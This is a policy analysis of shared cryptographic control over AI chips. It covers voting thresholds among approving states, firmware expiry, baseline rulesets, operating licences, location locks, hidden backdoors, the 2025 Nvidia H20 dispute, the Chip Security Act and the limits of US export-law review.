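The main drawback of requiring several approvers is slow change. As a rough illustration, suppose each approver independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a well-founded safety rule. The chance that all of them accept it is then 73 per cent with three approvers, 59 per cent with five and 39 per cent with nine. Real governments do not decide independently, and bargaining could win over a reluctant one. But bargaining takes time, and Aarne and Petrie worry that the technology may move faster than the approvers.

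Unanimity also lets the most risk-tolerant approver determine when a restriction passes. Three approvers might be willing to restrict a type of training once they put the yearly risk of catastrophe at 1, 3 and 10 per cent respectively. Even if they all agree on the size of the risk, the restriction passes only when it reaches 10 per cent. A larger and more varied group protects better against abuse but is also more likely to include a government that will tolerate high risk.

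An update that relaxes a rule also needs every approver's signature, so a single approver can keep the rule in force, either out of caution or because it profits from the rule. Unanimity therefore protects users better against new abuses than against a bad rule already on their chips.

Aarne and Petrie expect the approvers to be a few powerful states or blocs. Smaller states might see little reason to join such a system, so the proposal would let a group of them act as one approver. The group's voting rules would determine how much influence each member had. The choice of approvers is political, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of technical methods for verifying and enforcing AI treaties, does not cover institutions or disputes over sovereignty.

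It also matters who holds the key inside each state. *Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) proposes signed computing licences for AI agents and gives authority over the system to whoever holds the signing key, which could be a regulator, an escrow agent or a set number of representatives. A state could similarly divide its approver key between its government and its legislature, so that a president could not sign alone. Aarne and Petrie mention that a state's votes could go to several independent representatives, but they expect governments to make those representatives vote together.

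### Voting instead of unanimity

The main alternative is a vote, in which an update passes if it carries at least k of n possible signatures. Some states could have more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie think that large multinational companies might have enough bargaining power to get their own votes.

Voting makes it much easier to pass a rule that most members want. If nine approvers each had one vote and a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, as in the example above, at least six would agree 99 per cent of the time. The pace would also depend on the sixth most cautious approver, so three governments willing to take greater risks could not hold up the rule.

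But a coalition could use the same procedure against a state it had outvoted. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the coalition might want to punish the state over a political disagreement, or force a leading AI developer to share its technology. A major state would therefore want enough votes to block a rule on its own.

How many is that? If a state withholds b votes, the others can supply at most n − b. The update fails only if n − b is less than k, so the state needs

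b ≥ n − k + 1.

Aarne and Petrie put the number of votes needed to block an update at n − k, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number needed to pass it. The correct number is n − k + 1. With nine votes and a threshold of six, a state needs four votes to block an update, because if it has only three, the other six can pass it. Their formula is also wrong when updates require unanimity (k = n), since it gives zero when the number needed to block is one.

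A one-vote difference in the threshold could matter a lot in a negotiation. Suppose three rival blocs hold three votes each. Any two blocs can impose rules on the third if the threshold is six, but every bloc has a veto if it is seven. A bloc that relied on the published formula might accept three votes and a threshold of six, believing it was safe.

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on blocking shares, which would bring the system back close to requiring unanimity. One argument they give against vetoes is that a supermajority could restrain a state that was about to gain overwhelming power through AI. Governments might accept this if none of them knew which state it would be, but they can currently make a good guess. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites 2025 figures from Epoch AI, a research institute, that put about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the US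 and about 15 per cent in China.

A system could also use different voting thresholds for different updates. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changes to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a number within a fixed range. This would speed up routine corrections, but a wide range could give the smaller majority a great deal of power. If a simple majority could set the training limit anywhere between 10^24 and 10^27 operations, it could stop most frontier development without changing the main rules.

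The most sensitive updates would change the voting system itself, by adding or removing signers or altering the threshold k. If six of nine votes are enough for that, six states can delete the other three states' keys and exclude them from every later vote. Petrie and colleagues (2024) listed the consequences of changing the signers as an open question. An obvious protection would be to require every signer's approval for changes to the list or the threshold, even if ordinary rule changes needed only six. But the others could then never remove a signer against its will, however badly its government behaved.

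The 2024 report also left open what would happen if somebody stole or deleted a key. Voting would handle deletion better than unanimity. With a threshold of six out of nine, updates could continue after the loss of three keys, and a thief would have to steal six keys to forge an update. Under unanimity, a thief would need all nine, but the loss of a single key would stop every update, so a government could block updates by pretending to have lost its own key.

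### When a veto can shut down the chips

If the firmware has an expiry date, a veto can stop the chips instead of just preserving the existing rules. Suppose the current firmware expires on 31 March and one approver refuses to sign a successor. If there is no way to extend the old version, every covered chip locks down on 1 April. The other governments must give the approver what it wants or lose the use of their AI data centres. The threat would be most dangerous from an approver that had secretly found a way round the controls, because its own chips would keep running.

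*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes expiry dates for governments' powers. When a law expires, the people under it regain their freedom, so officials have to argue for its renewal. Firmware expiry instead puts the pressure on whoever objects to the new rules, because users lose the use of their chips when the firmware lapses.

The paper also repeats a comparison between joint signatures and the locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from being activated unless several authorised people agree. However, a weapon is safest when a lack of agreement keeps it locked, while a locked chip might have been running a hospital's diagnostic software.

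Aarne and Petrie would weaken the shutdown threat by letting some of the approvers extend the lifetime of the current firmware when they cannot all agree on new rules. The system might require only one signature, or a majority. But if one signature is enough, an approver could sign a stricter update with all the others, then secretly sign an extension of the old version and keep using it in some of its data centres. Nothing on those chips would show that a newer update existed.

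These two dangers pull directly against each other. If e of n signatures can extend the firmware, it takes n − e + 1 refusals to force a shutdown and e signatures to keep the old rules running in secret. The two numbers always add up to n + 1. With nine approvers, the options look like this:

| Signatures needed for an extension | Refusals needed to force a shutdown | Approvers needed to extend old rules secretly |
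|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 (a majority) | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |

If a single signature can extend a rule, the one government that benefits from an abusive rule could also keep renewing it after all the others had turned against it, because repeal needs everyone's agreement.

A majority requirement avoids both extremes and is probably the best compromise for a large group. It works less well for a small one because, with three approvers, two blocs could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. They could also sign an extension and withhold it from the third bloc, so that only its chips stopped. If the extension worked on every chip, though, one leaked copy would keep the third bloc's chips running. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome such leverage over others if a group used it to demand safer AI or a fairer share of the benefits. A group could just as easily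 use it for extortion.

Secret extensions would be less useful if other states could detect them. Chips could attest to their firmware version, and rollback protection would stop owners from reinstalling the old version afterwards. A government could still hide chips by declaring them missing. The attestation would also have to withstand physical attack by a state. Ansari finds that commercial systems still fall well short of this, although the gap is narrowing.

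Rollback protection also gives states a reason to delay updates. A state that installed a new update after everyone else would, for a while, be the only one able to break the new rules. Its advantage would end when the old firmware expired, which is a reason to keep firmware lifetimes short.

Another remedy would keep each approver's private signing key inside a guarantee processor that put a serial number or time stamp on everything it signed and could not sign two conflicting versions for the same period. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research, but the serial numbers could expose a secret extension. For example, if the other approvers had seen one approver's signatures 40 and 42, they could demand to see 41.

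Petrie and Aarne point out that proving an approver has not signed something would probably require evidence from every device that holds its key. The proof would fail if a copy of the key existed elsewhere. Governments would therefore have to generate their keys inside sealed devices that prevent the keys from being copied out, while the other approvers watch.

Some people might prefer to limit the shutdown power to the most dangerous work. Aarne and Petrie propose that chips for AI research and development would run only while all the approvers continued to consent. Without that consent, chips that served existing models would fall back to rules that allowed ordinary use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a related system in which several parties share the power to start a frontier training run. The hospital's software would keep running under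 such a system, but each approver would have power over every other country's AI industry.

### Limits on what future rules may contain

Voting protects users only while enough approvers are willing to refuse. A fixed limit in the device could protect them even if every approver wanted to remove it. Petrie and Aarne explain that this would require a part of the guarantee logic that nobody could modify, so the approvers could not fix any mistakes in it.

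The most developed proposal is the baseline ruleset, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. In one version, a chip would allow any computation if the chip was part of a small enough cluster. The chips would confirm which chips were in the cluster, add up their computing capacity, and limit traffic in and out so that nobody could combine many small clusters into a large one. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues suggested averaging this traffic over several days, so that users could load their data quickly and take out the results at the end.

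Suppose the baseline allowed clusters of 100 chips that each performed 10^15 operations per second. Even at full speed, a cluster would need 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, for a training run of 10^26 operations. But it could run many existing models or train a small one. No ruleset could censor small models everywhere, and a university department or a newspaper could keep working whatever the approvers decided, although the police could still seize its chips.

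A baseline would also make the disputes over voting less serious. If expired firmware still allowed most ordinary uses, the system might not need extensions, and an outvoted state could fall back to the baseline instead of accepting a new ruleset. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would satisfy a major power, which would have to give up frontier research while the dispute lasted.

A baseline is technically difficult because it has to be right from the start. Owners could decline any correction, so a loophole would remain open on every chip already in use. Developers might exploit one by splitting a large AI system into separately trained "expert" networks that need little communication, and running each on its own small cluster. Rollback protection would also need an exception for the baseline, and attackers would look for flaws in that exception. Aarne and Petrie think baselines would be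 very hard to implement in early flexHEGs and might have to come later.

Better algorithms could also make a safe baseline dangerous. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a run of 10^26 operations would need only about 10^23 after ten years, and the 100 chips could finish it in about 11 days. The approvers might then agree unanimously that small clusters had become a threat and still be unable to restrict them. Petrie and colleagues' 2024 report therefore recommends setting the limit conservatively. It also suggests comparing the limit with the amount of computing that people can already get from uncontrolled chips, since a tighter limit would achieve little.

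A company that serves a large model to millions of people can't rely on small clusters. For users who need large clusters, Petrie and colleagues suggest irrevocably allowed workloads. Authorities would sign a specific task as safe, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards, or a common scientific simulation. The chips would then always permit that task, even on large clusters. If the authorities signed the most popular models, most chips that serve users might need no operating licence, and only developers would have to apply for one. A government that later objected to a signed model's answers could not use the chips to shut the model down.

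If one state can sign a model's approval by itself, it can approve its own forbidden work. If every approver must agree, however, a government that censors political speech can keep a model it dislikes off the approved list. A signature can identify an exact model, but even a harmless correction to that model would then need a new approval.

The larger safety problem is that nobody could withdraw the permission. If researchers discovered a year after release that a model could help terrorists design a biological weapon, covered chips would keep running it. Petrie and colleagues warn that a model's full potential for misuse may become clear only long after its release.

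Aarne and Petrie also consider a ratchet, under which later updates could loosen the rules but never tighten them. This would be easier to build than the other limits, because making updates voluntary has almost the same effect. Owners would install only the updates that benefited them. A later government could not add a reporting duty or licence requirement that was absent when the owner bought the chip. A ratchet would therefore protect all of the owner's original freedom, not just the minimum that a baseline protects.

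It would also prevent governments from responding to new evidence. The approvers could not ban a training method on existing chips if researchers found that it produced dangerous models, nor could they compel a security repair. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues suggested a gentler form of pressure, in which up-to-date chips would not work with outdated ones or send them certain frontier models. They were unsure whether this would persuade enough owners to update. If it did, owners would have to accept restrictive updates to obtain those models, and the ratchet would give them little protection.

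A ratchet could also start from very strict rules. Aarne and Petrie imagine a major incident that convinces governments that advanced AI is dangerous but leaves them unsure how dangerous. New chips would block all workloads above a moderate size, and the approvers would add exceptions as they learned which workloads were safe. At first this would affect only a small part of the world's computing, because almost all existing chips would lack the restrictions.

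*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that choosing between a list of permitted functions and a list of forbidden ones probably affects whether such controls are feasible. The choice also affects the risk of abuse. With a list of permitted functions, users need approval before they can do anything new, and if approval must be unanimous, one government could block a request that mainly benefited a rival.

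The most ambitious limit would make the guarantee processor reject certain kinds of future update no matter who had signed them. It could, for example, reject any update that sent users' data to a government. A requirement that updates treat states fairly is probably too vague to program. Even a precise prohibition is hard to enforce, because firmware can be any program at all, and no automatic check can reliably predict everything that an arbitrary program will do.

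Numerical limits are more practical. The designers could fix the program and let later updates change only a few numbers within set ranges. *Resourced Authority* uses a similar limit against users, with a maximum in the hardware that no licence can exceed. A limit on the approvers would instead be a minimum, so that no update could, for example, reduce the permitted size of a training run below 10^23 operations. The approvers then could not update existing chips to address a danger that had little to do with size, such as a small model unusually good at designing pathogens.

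## Limits on switching off or spying on one user's chips

Shared signatures can stop a government from rewriting the common rules, but officials can still target one person's chips without changing those rules. They might demand records of what the chips have done, withhold a signature that the chips need, or use a function hidden from the owner. The simplest safeguard is to limit the controls to verification and leave out enforcement.

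### Chips that can only prove things

Petrie and colleagues claim that verification-only flexHEGs "would not give states any coercive power that they did not already have". An owner could decline to prove something and keep using the chip.

A government could pass a law that fines any company that refuses to prove which documents it used to train a model. The chip would still let the company refuse, but the fine could make refusal unaffordable. This would be an ordinary use of the system, since Aarne and Petrie expect verification to depend on the threat of punishment outside the chip. The hardware works the same way whether the law is meant to prevent dangerous training runs or to stop companies from training on banned books.

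The chips would also create records that officials could demand. Petrie and colleagues describe signed records, which they call receipts, that could include hashes of the training data. An official with a copy of a banned book might be able to compute its hash and look for a match in the receipts. Chips could also log what they had sent to which other chips, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that owners might have to explain any period when a chip was switched off. Without such hardware, a company could often truthfully say that no reliable record existed. Verification would therefore add some coercive power, though much less than an off switch would.

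When companies can easily prove that they are not running a banned model, those that refuse on principle also attract more suspicion. Suppose that 2 per cent of companies run a model that the government has banned, and that all of them refuse to prove otherwise. If proof is so burdensome that half of the innocent companies also refuse, only about 4 per cent of those refusing run the model. If proof is easy and only 5 per cent of the innocent companies refuse, the share rises to about 29 per cent.

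Keeping fewer records would help limit spying. A chip could store the total number of operations in a training run without any hashes of the data, or delete detailed receipts after a fixed period. Officials couldn't demand records that were never made or had been deleted, but other states couldn't check them either, so a treaty would have to settle how long chips keep their evidence.

The protection disappears if permission to use a chip depends on providing proof of acceptable use. Petrie and Aarne suggest this arrangement for existing chips, using modified firmware and reporting software. An authority would renew a chip's licence only after auditors had received the evidence. Owners could still withhold it, but their chips would stop working when the licence ran out.

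### Who signs an operating licence

An authority that wants to switch off a chip can decline to renew the chip's operating licence and wait for the current one to expire. If it decides at a random moment, the average wait is 45 days with 90-day licences and three and a half days with weekly ones. Short licences stop a stolen chip sooner, but they leave a wrongly targeted user less time to find a lawyer or move important work elsewhere.

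A licence could cover all use of a chip, only large training runs, or a single run. If only large runs need a licence, a hostile government can delay a developer's next model but can't stop a newspaper from using an existing one. A baseline ruleset would protect the newspaper in a similar way.

Several governments could also share the licensing power. Petrie and colleagues describe two arrangements. In one, every government in a group must sign each licence, which makes it internationally accountable. In the other, any one government's signature is enough, so the chip would stop only if all of them refused. Aarne and Petrie suggest the second as a protection against abuse.

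The difference is very large. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each of five states independently refuses a particular user for abusive reasons 10 per cent of the time. If all five must sign, the chip stops with probability

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41.

If any one signature is enough, the probability is

0.1^5 = 0.00001, or 0.001 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies when refusal is justified. Suppose the user is planning something dangerous, and each state independently recognises this and refuses 90 per cent of the time. The table adds a majority rule, which Petrie and colleagues also mention.

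| Signatures needed for a licence | Chip disabled, if each state abusively refuses 10% of the time | Chip disabled, if each state justifiably refuses 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 41% | 99.999% |
| Any three | 0.9% | 99% |
| Any one | 0.001% | 59% |

If a licence needs only one government's signature, the dangerous user keeps a working chip about four times in ten. One mistaken or sympathetic government can sign, and smugglers would look for one that will.

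Real governments don't decide independently. Allies share intelligence, so one false accusation could persuade all of them, and a powerful state could press the others to refuse. If the other four states copied the first in half of all cases, the risk of an abusive shutdown under the any-one rule would rise from 0.001 per cent to about 5 per cent. The majority rule would carry a slightly higher risk, 5.4 per cent, but would stop the dangerous user 95 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the any-one rule. A majority rule therefore looks like the better compromise when governments tend to act together.

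A government might, however, license a user precisely because its rival had refused, which would help a dissident and a terrorist equally. The any-one rule protects users best when the group includes governments that dislike each other. A group of close allies would give much less protection than one would expect from the number of signatures.

### Location locks

A location lock puts a chip into a restricted mode if the chip cannot confirm that it is in a permitted place. Like a location check, it relies on a timed exchange with a trusted server called a landmark. Aarne and Petrie say such a lock is less open to abuse than a licence, because whoever owns the landmarks could decide where chips may run but could not single out particular devices.

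That is true only if the landmark's operator cannot tell which device sent a request. Petrie and colleagues point out that if requests identify the sender, the operator can shut down a particular chip by not answering it. The operator could also answer late. A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that a chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, since light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways. Delaying the reply by another 10 milliseconds would double that limit to 3,000 kilometres, and the chip might then fail the test without having moved.

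One remedy is to make the requests anonymous, so that a landmark can tell that a request came from a genuine device but not which one. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the authority could refuse to answer anyone who stayed anonymous. If the firmware gave devices no way to identify themselves, the operator could cut off one user only by cutting off every chip that relied on the landmark, and so many users would complain that the abuse would be hard to hide. This protection would not help the owner of the only data centre in the area. The sender's internet address might also reveal who made the request.

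Chips could also accept landmarks belonging to several states, so that no single state could disable the chips just by shutting down the landmarks on its territory. The foreign landmarks would have to be fairly close to the chips, perhaps in a neighbouring country, because a landmark on another continent can't show that a chip is in the right country.

Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, proposes a method that avoids requests. Satellites would continuously broadcast signed signals, and an antenna at the data centre would pass them to the chips through a one-way link. The chips would work out their own location without contacting anyone. Since every receiver in an area would get the same broadcast, the satellite operator would have no obvious way to single out one customer.

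Location checks can also reveal where people keep their chips. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that a tracking system could expose sensitive sites and give attackers a new target. The flexHEG design could limit what these checks reveal. A chip that measured its own position could prove that it was in the permitted area without revealing exactly where. If a landmark took the measurement, the chip could delay its answer so that the result only just confirmed it was in the permitted area. Neither method would satisfy officials who wanted the address of every data centre, but a register of owners would give them much of that information anyway.

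Records that an authority can prove would help with both licences and location locks. The authority's signature on a licence proves that the licence exists. Petrie and colleagues note that proving nobody has issued a licence is technically harder. If a state reported chips as missing, other states would want this proof to be sure that the first state was not secretly running them. Under the any-one rule, every licensing state would have to provide it.

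A user whose licence has lapsed needs different evidence, because the authority may simply not have responded, leaving no signed record. A public log of time-stamped requests, with a duty to sign an answer to each one, would let the user prove that the authority had refused. A lawyer could also use the log to show that the authority refused mostly one party's supporters. National law would still have to provide the right to a hearing before the chip stopped.

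### Functions that nobody has disclosed

All of these protections assume that the device does what its makers claim. A hidden function, or backdoor, could copy a user's data or disable the chip without any licence decision. Petrie and Aarne's design goals rule out backdoors for surveillance or control, and require that outsiders be able to check that the system works as expected.

Under Dalrymple's stricter test, owners must be able to trust that no authority can secretly watch their computations, whatever firmware it installs later. Governments could still block some computations, but only under policies they had openly disclosed. Those policies could still be unjust, but the people they harmed would at least know what they were challenging.

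Publishing the design is the usual first step. An essay from IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends open development so that independent security researchers can check for hidden weaknesses and backdoors. Aarne and Petrie agree but doubt that this would satisfy suspicious governments. They cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately put subtle weaknesses into two US encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Flaws in physical defences might be even harder to spot, because the methods for proving that such defences work are less developed.

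Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that rival states could design the most sensitive parts together. Each side would have to justify every design choice, and a feature that nobody could explain would arouse suspicion. This would take time and a lot of cooperation, and the governments might have little of either.

Rival blocs that could not work together might each supply a guarantee processor for the same device. Both processors would perform the same checks, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. A secret instruction in one processor to leak data or permit a forbidden training run would fail, because the other processor would not produce the same output. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the added cost might rise from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price, which they think buyers could tolerate.

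But duplication protects less well against a hidden off switch. If either bloc could make its own processor give a wrong answer, the outputs would differ and the device would lock down. As with a licence that needs every signature, each bloc could then stop the other's chips. The second processor would benefit a user who mainly feared surveillance, but a user who mainly feared being cut off might be worse off.

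Each bloc could also make the protective casings for the other's chips, since each has a reason to build a casing that the other cannot defeat. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this to the guarantee processor, because a deliberate flaw in its licensing functions could let the bloc that made it restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways.

Inspectors would also have to check finished devices to confirm that nobody can trigger the casing's tamper response remotely, since published drawings show only the intended design. A hidden trigger could disable a chip permanently, whereas an authority can always renew a lapsed licence.

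### Checking what the factory builds

A sound design gives little protection if the factory builds something else. Aarne and Petrie propose that cameras and staff from each major bloc monitor production continuously, with strict access controls and background checks on workers. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, with chips assigned to laboratories at random. Manufacturing equipment might even produce only the approved design unless an international representative authorised a change. Security researchers could obtain randomly chosen devices, and the overseers would pay them for any weaknesses they found.

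The proposed sampling of one finished device in 1,000 would do little to protect a single user, since it has about a 10 per cent chance of including any chip from an altered batch of 100. If the target is a newspaper with one eight-chip server, the chance falls to 0.8 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a batch of 100, inspectors would need to examine nearly 3 per cent of all production, about 30 times the proposed share.

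Random delivery would protect a single user better. Suppose a factory makes one million devices, a government secretly alters 100 of them, and the target buys 100. If devices are assigned at random, the chance that the target receives at least one altered device is about 1 per cent. The government would have to alter about 10,000 devices to expect one to reach the target. A sample of one in 1,000 devices would then almost certainly include some altered ones, and the plot would fail as long as the examiners recognised the alteration.

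This protection depends on nobody interfering with the assignment or changing the devices afterwards. Aarne and Petrie want tamper-evident packaging for every journey between facilities. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends that the casing itself make tampering easy for an inspector to notice. An owner who feared interference during delivery or repair could use the same evidence, provided they could inspect the casing without relying on the government they suspected.

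A government might also try to send special firmware to one user after the chips are delivered. Under a common ruleset, all chips of the same type should receive the same firmware, so owners could check whether their firmware's hash matched the one other owners had received. If it didn't, they would have a reason not to install the firmware. But owners would have to check before their existing firmware expired, and the check would not work if each customer normally received a customised version.

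### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Suspicion of a hidden off switch has already disrupted trade in AI chips, although no flexHEG exists. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less advanced AI chip that Nvidia sold in China. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), referred to US lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and to unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. The regulator asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents, but gave no technical evidence in its statement that the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely.

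Nvidia answered the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control. In a later statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also opposed adding such functions. It compared them to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption device that gave the government a way to read protected communications. Researchers found serious flaws in that chip. Nvidia accepted optional software that customers control, but argued that a built-in off switch would be a permanent weakness that criminals and hostile states could exploit.

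The comparison fits a secret backdoor better than it fits an openly disclosed operating licence, which does not have to reveal anyone's data. But Nvidia's warning about single points of failure applies to licences too. If one authority issued them all and its signing system broke down, every chip whose licence was due for renewal would stop working.

Within two weeks of Nvidia's denial, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, particularly for government or national security work. The summons itself carried no penalty. However, Geopolitechs notes that after the US memory-chip maker Micron failed a Chinese security review in 2023, operators of critical infrastructure had to stop using its products, and other companies became wary of them. An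 unproven suspicion can therefore reduce a manufacturer's sales, which gives it a commercial reason to let outsiders examine its designs.

US policy has since moved closer to what the Chinese regulator described. In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can identify which country the chips are in. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that it could meet the tracking requirements of a proposed law, the Chip Security Act. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account. Nvidia's industry association had called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable in March 2026.

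On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some cloud companies outside the US, while Congress was investigating how Nvidia chips had reached China. The software verifies each chip's identity and location so that US export officials can audit them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that it already covered more than 100,000 chips. Hoefer's 2025 argument that nobody could track chips in real time at scale looks weaker as a result, but his warning about exposing sensitive sites still applies.

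Reporting a chip's location is very different from switching it off, but within a year the reporting software went from optional to a condition of business for some cloud companies. The dominant supplier could impose the requirement itself, so no government had to pass a law punishing refusal. The change is a practical test of the claim that users of verification-only hardware can always decline, since these companies must now provide proof of location or find another supplier.

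Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad but would not let officials disable a chip. By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but the bill had not yet passed. A version that a House committee approved in March also told the department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

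Foster wants to go further and, Infobae reports, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. If the US government alone issued those licences, no other state could keep a wrongly refused chip running. Under the assumptions of the earlier illustration, the user would face a 10 per cent risk of an abusive refusal, compared with 0.001 per cent if any one of five states could sign.

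## National laws limiting what officials may order

A user whose chips need one government's licences to keep running has to rely on that government's law, and on a court that can act before the chips stop. Existing laws on exports, investment and government purchasing provide partial versions of the protections such a user would need, and examples of how officials get round them.

### What a protective statute would contain

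A legislature could include ten rules in a law on chip-level controls:

| Rule | Abuse it blocks | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| A closed list of purposes | Disabling chips to punish a critic or help a favoured company | Describing the critic as one of the listed threats |
| A narrow definition of covered chips | Extending the controls to ordinary computers | Telling a cloud company to drop the user |
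| Approval from a judge or other body independent of the agency that wants the order | An agency acting on its own suspicion or grudge | Giving the judge a one-sided account |
| Notice and a hearing before disablement | A shutdown based on a mistake or a false accusation | Letting a licence lapse without issuing any order |
| Emergency orders that expire within days | Using a supposed crisis to avoid the hearing | Issuing a new emergency order whenever the old one expires |
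| A right to refuse unlawful demands for verification | Searching through research records without good reason | Making proof a condition of a contract or permit |
| Publication of orders and reasons | Secretly targeting a group | Classifying the reasons |
| Independent audit | Discrimination that no single case would reveal | Making the real request by telephone |
| Compensation | Ruining a user through a shutdown that a court later cancels | Paying from public funds and treating the cost as acceptable |
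| Penalties for officials who sign unlawful orders | Deliberate misuse by officials who expect no consequences | Obtaining a legal opinion that the order is lawful |

Most of these rules apply to orders, so the statute would have to treat a failure to renew a chip's licence as an order to disable the chip, requiring the same reasons, notice and approval.

The law would also have to keep the chip running while the user challenged the decision. US administrative law already has a similar rule for paper licences. If someone with a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the old licence remains valid until the agency decides. But a chip stops when it has no fresh signature, so the law would have to require the authority to keep signing temporary licences. A stronger version would give the court its own key, so that a judge could license the chip if officials ignored a ruling.

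A time limit on each emergency order does not limit the total duration if officials can keep renewing the order. The US Commerce Department can suspend a company's export privileges without notice for up to 180 days to prevent an imminent violation, and it can renew the suspension. It suspended the privileges of the Iranian airline Mahan Air in 2008 and kept renewing the order for more than a decade, perhaps with good reason each time. A chip statute could limit an emergency order to seven days, let a judge extend it once, and forbid a new order based on the same facts.

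An audit could detect abuse that looks innocent in each case. Suppose the authority refuses 2 per cent of all licence applications, but auditors find that it refused 6 of 50 from prominent critics of the government, when they would expect about one refusal. If the critics were no more likely than anyone else to deserve refusal, the probability of six or more refusals would be about 1 in 2,000. This would justify an investigation, though it would not prove discrimination. The auditors would need access to all applications, including those that the authority never answered.

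If penalties covered honest mistakes, officials who feared prosecution might hesitate to stop a real terrorist. Limiting penalties to knowing violations would reduce this problem. Someone outside the government would also need the power to bring a case, because a government that ordered the abuse would be unlikely to prosecute the person who carried it out.

### What the Chip Security Act provides

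The Chip Security Act contains few of these protections. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, but on 4 December 2026 it still depended on Congress passing the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law. Eastland's sources said negotiators had made only minimal changes, but the House committee had already replaced the original wording, so the final details may differ from the 2025 texts.

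Those texts rely heavily on exporters. The bill as introduced in the Senate would require a company with an export licence to report credible information that a chip is not in the place named in the licence application, that it has gone to a different user, or that someone has tampered with it. An early text from the House Select Committee on China gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose this duty, and a July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee kept that requirement.

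Tampering includes any attempt to disable or mislead the location check, so an owner who switched the check off to protect a confidential site could be reported to the government. A competitor could also give the exporter false but credible information. Because a report does not prove that the owner did anything wrong, a well-drafted law would let the owner see and answer the accusation.

According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, the department could also verify a chip's owner and location and require licence holders to keep records. Kellerman argues in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that this could grow into a government database, and that officials could in any case subpoena exporters for their location data. PolicyRisk says the bill would give priority to privacy and confidentiality, but a general priority protects less than a ban on using the data for other purposes.

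A stricter rule would be compatible with the bill's aim. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, said that a tag on each exported chip should show which country it goes to. The law could let officials keep the country's name but require them to delete any more precise location data, unless they had evidence that someone had diverted the chip.

The Act does not require a kill switch, but it might lead to one, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* pointed out in September 2025. PolicyRisk says the department would spend up to a year studying further security mechanisms, and could then require manufacturers to add them within two years. PolicyRisk's summary mentions no rule against mechanisms that disable chips. Congress could close this gap by forbidding such mechanisms until it passes a separate law with its own safeguards.

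Such a ban would also have to cover indirect methods. Kellerman cites the F-35, an American fighter aircraft used by many US allies. It has no kill switch, but a former US defence official said it depends on maintenance, software updates and intelligence that the US can withhold. Chips whose firmware expires would allow the same kind of pressure.

Congress would do most of the review under the Act. The department would send it an unclassified report on the further mechanisms, with a classified annex if necessary, and later repeat the study every year for three years. These reports would help legislators notice if the programme expanded. PolicyRisk's summaries describe no hearing or appeal for an owner whom the department wrongly accuses.

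### How export law limits judicial review

Someone harmed by a US agency's decision can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). A court can cancel the decision if officials broke the law, skipped a required procedure or acted arbitrarily. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control functions from this kind of review. It also exempts them from the APA's general rules on public consultation, hearings and licences, including the rule that keeps a licence valid while an agency considers renewing it.

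The exclusion has limits. The Commerce Department must offer a hearing before it imposes a civil penalty. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court concluded that under an earlier export law with a similar exclusion, courts could still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials had exceeded their powers. But a company refused a licence can usually appeal only within the department, and a judge would not review whether the evidence supported the refusal.

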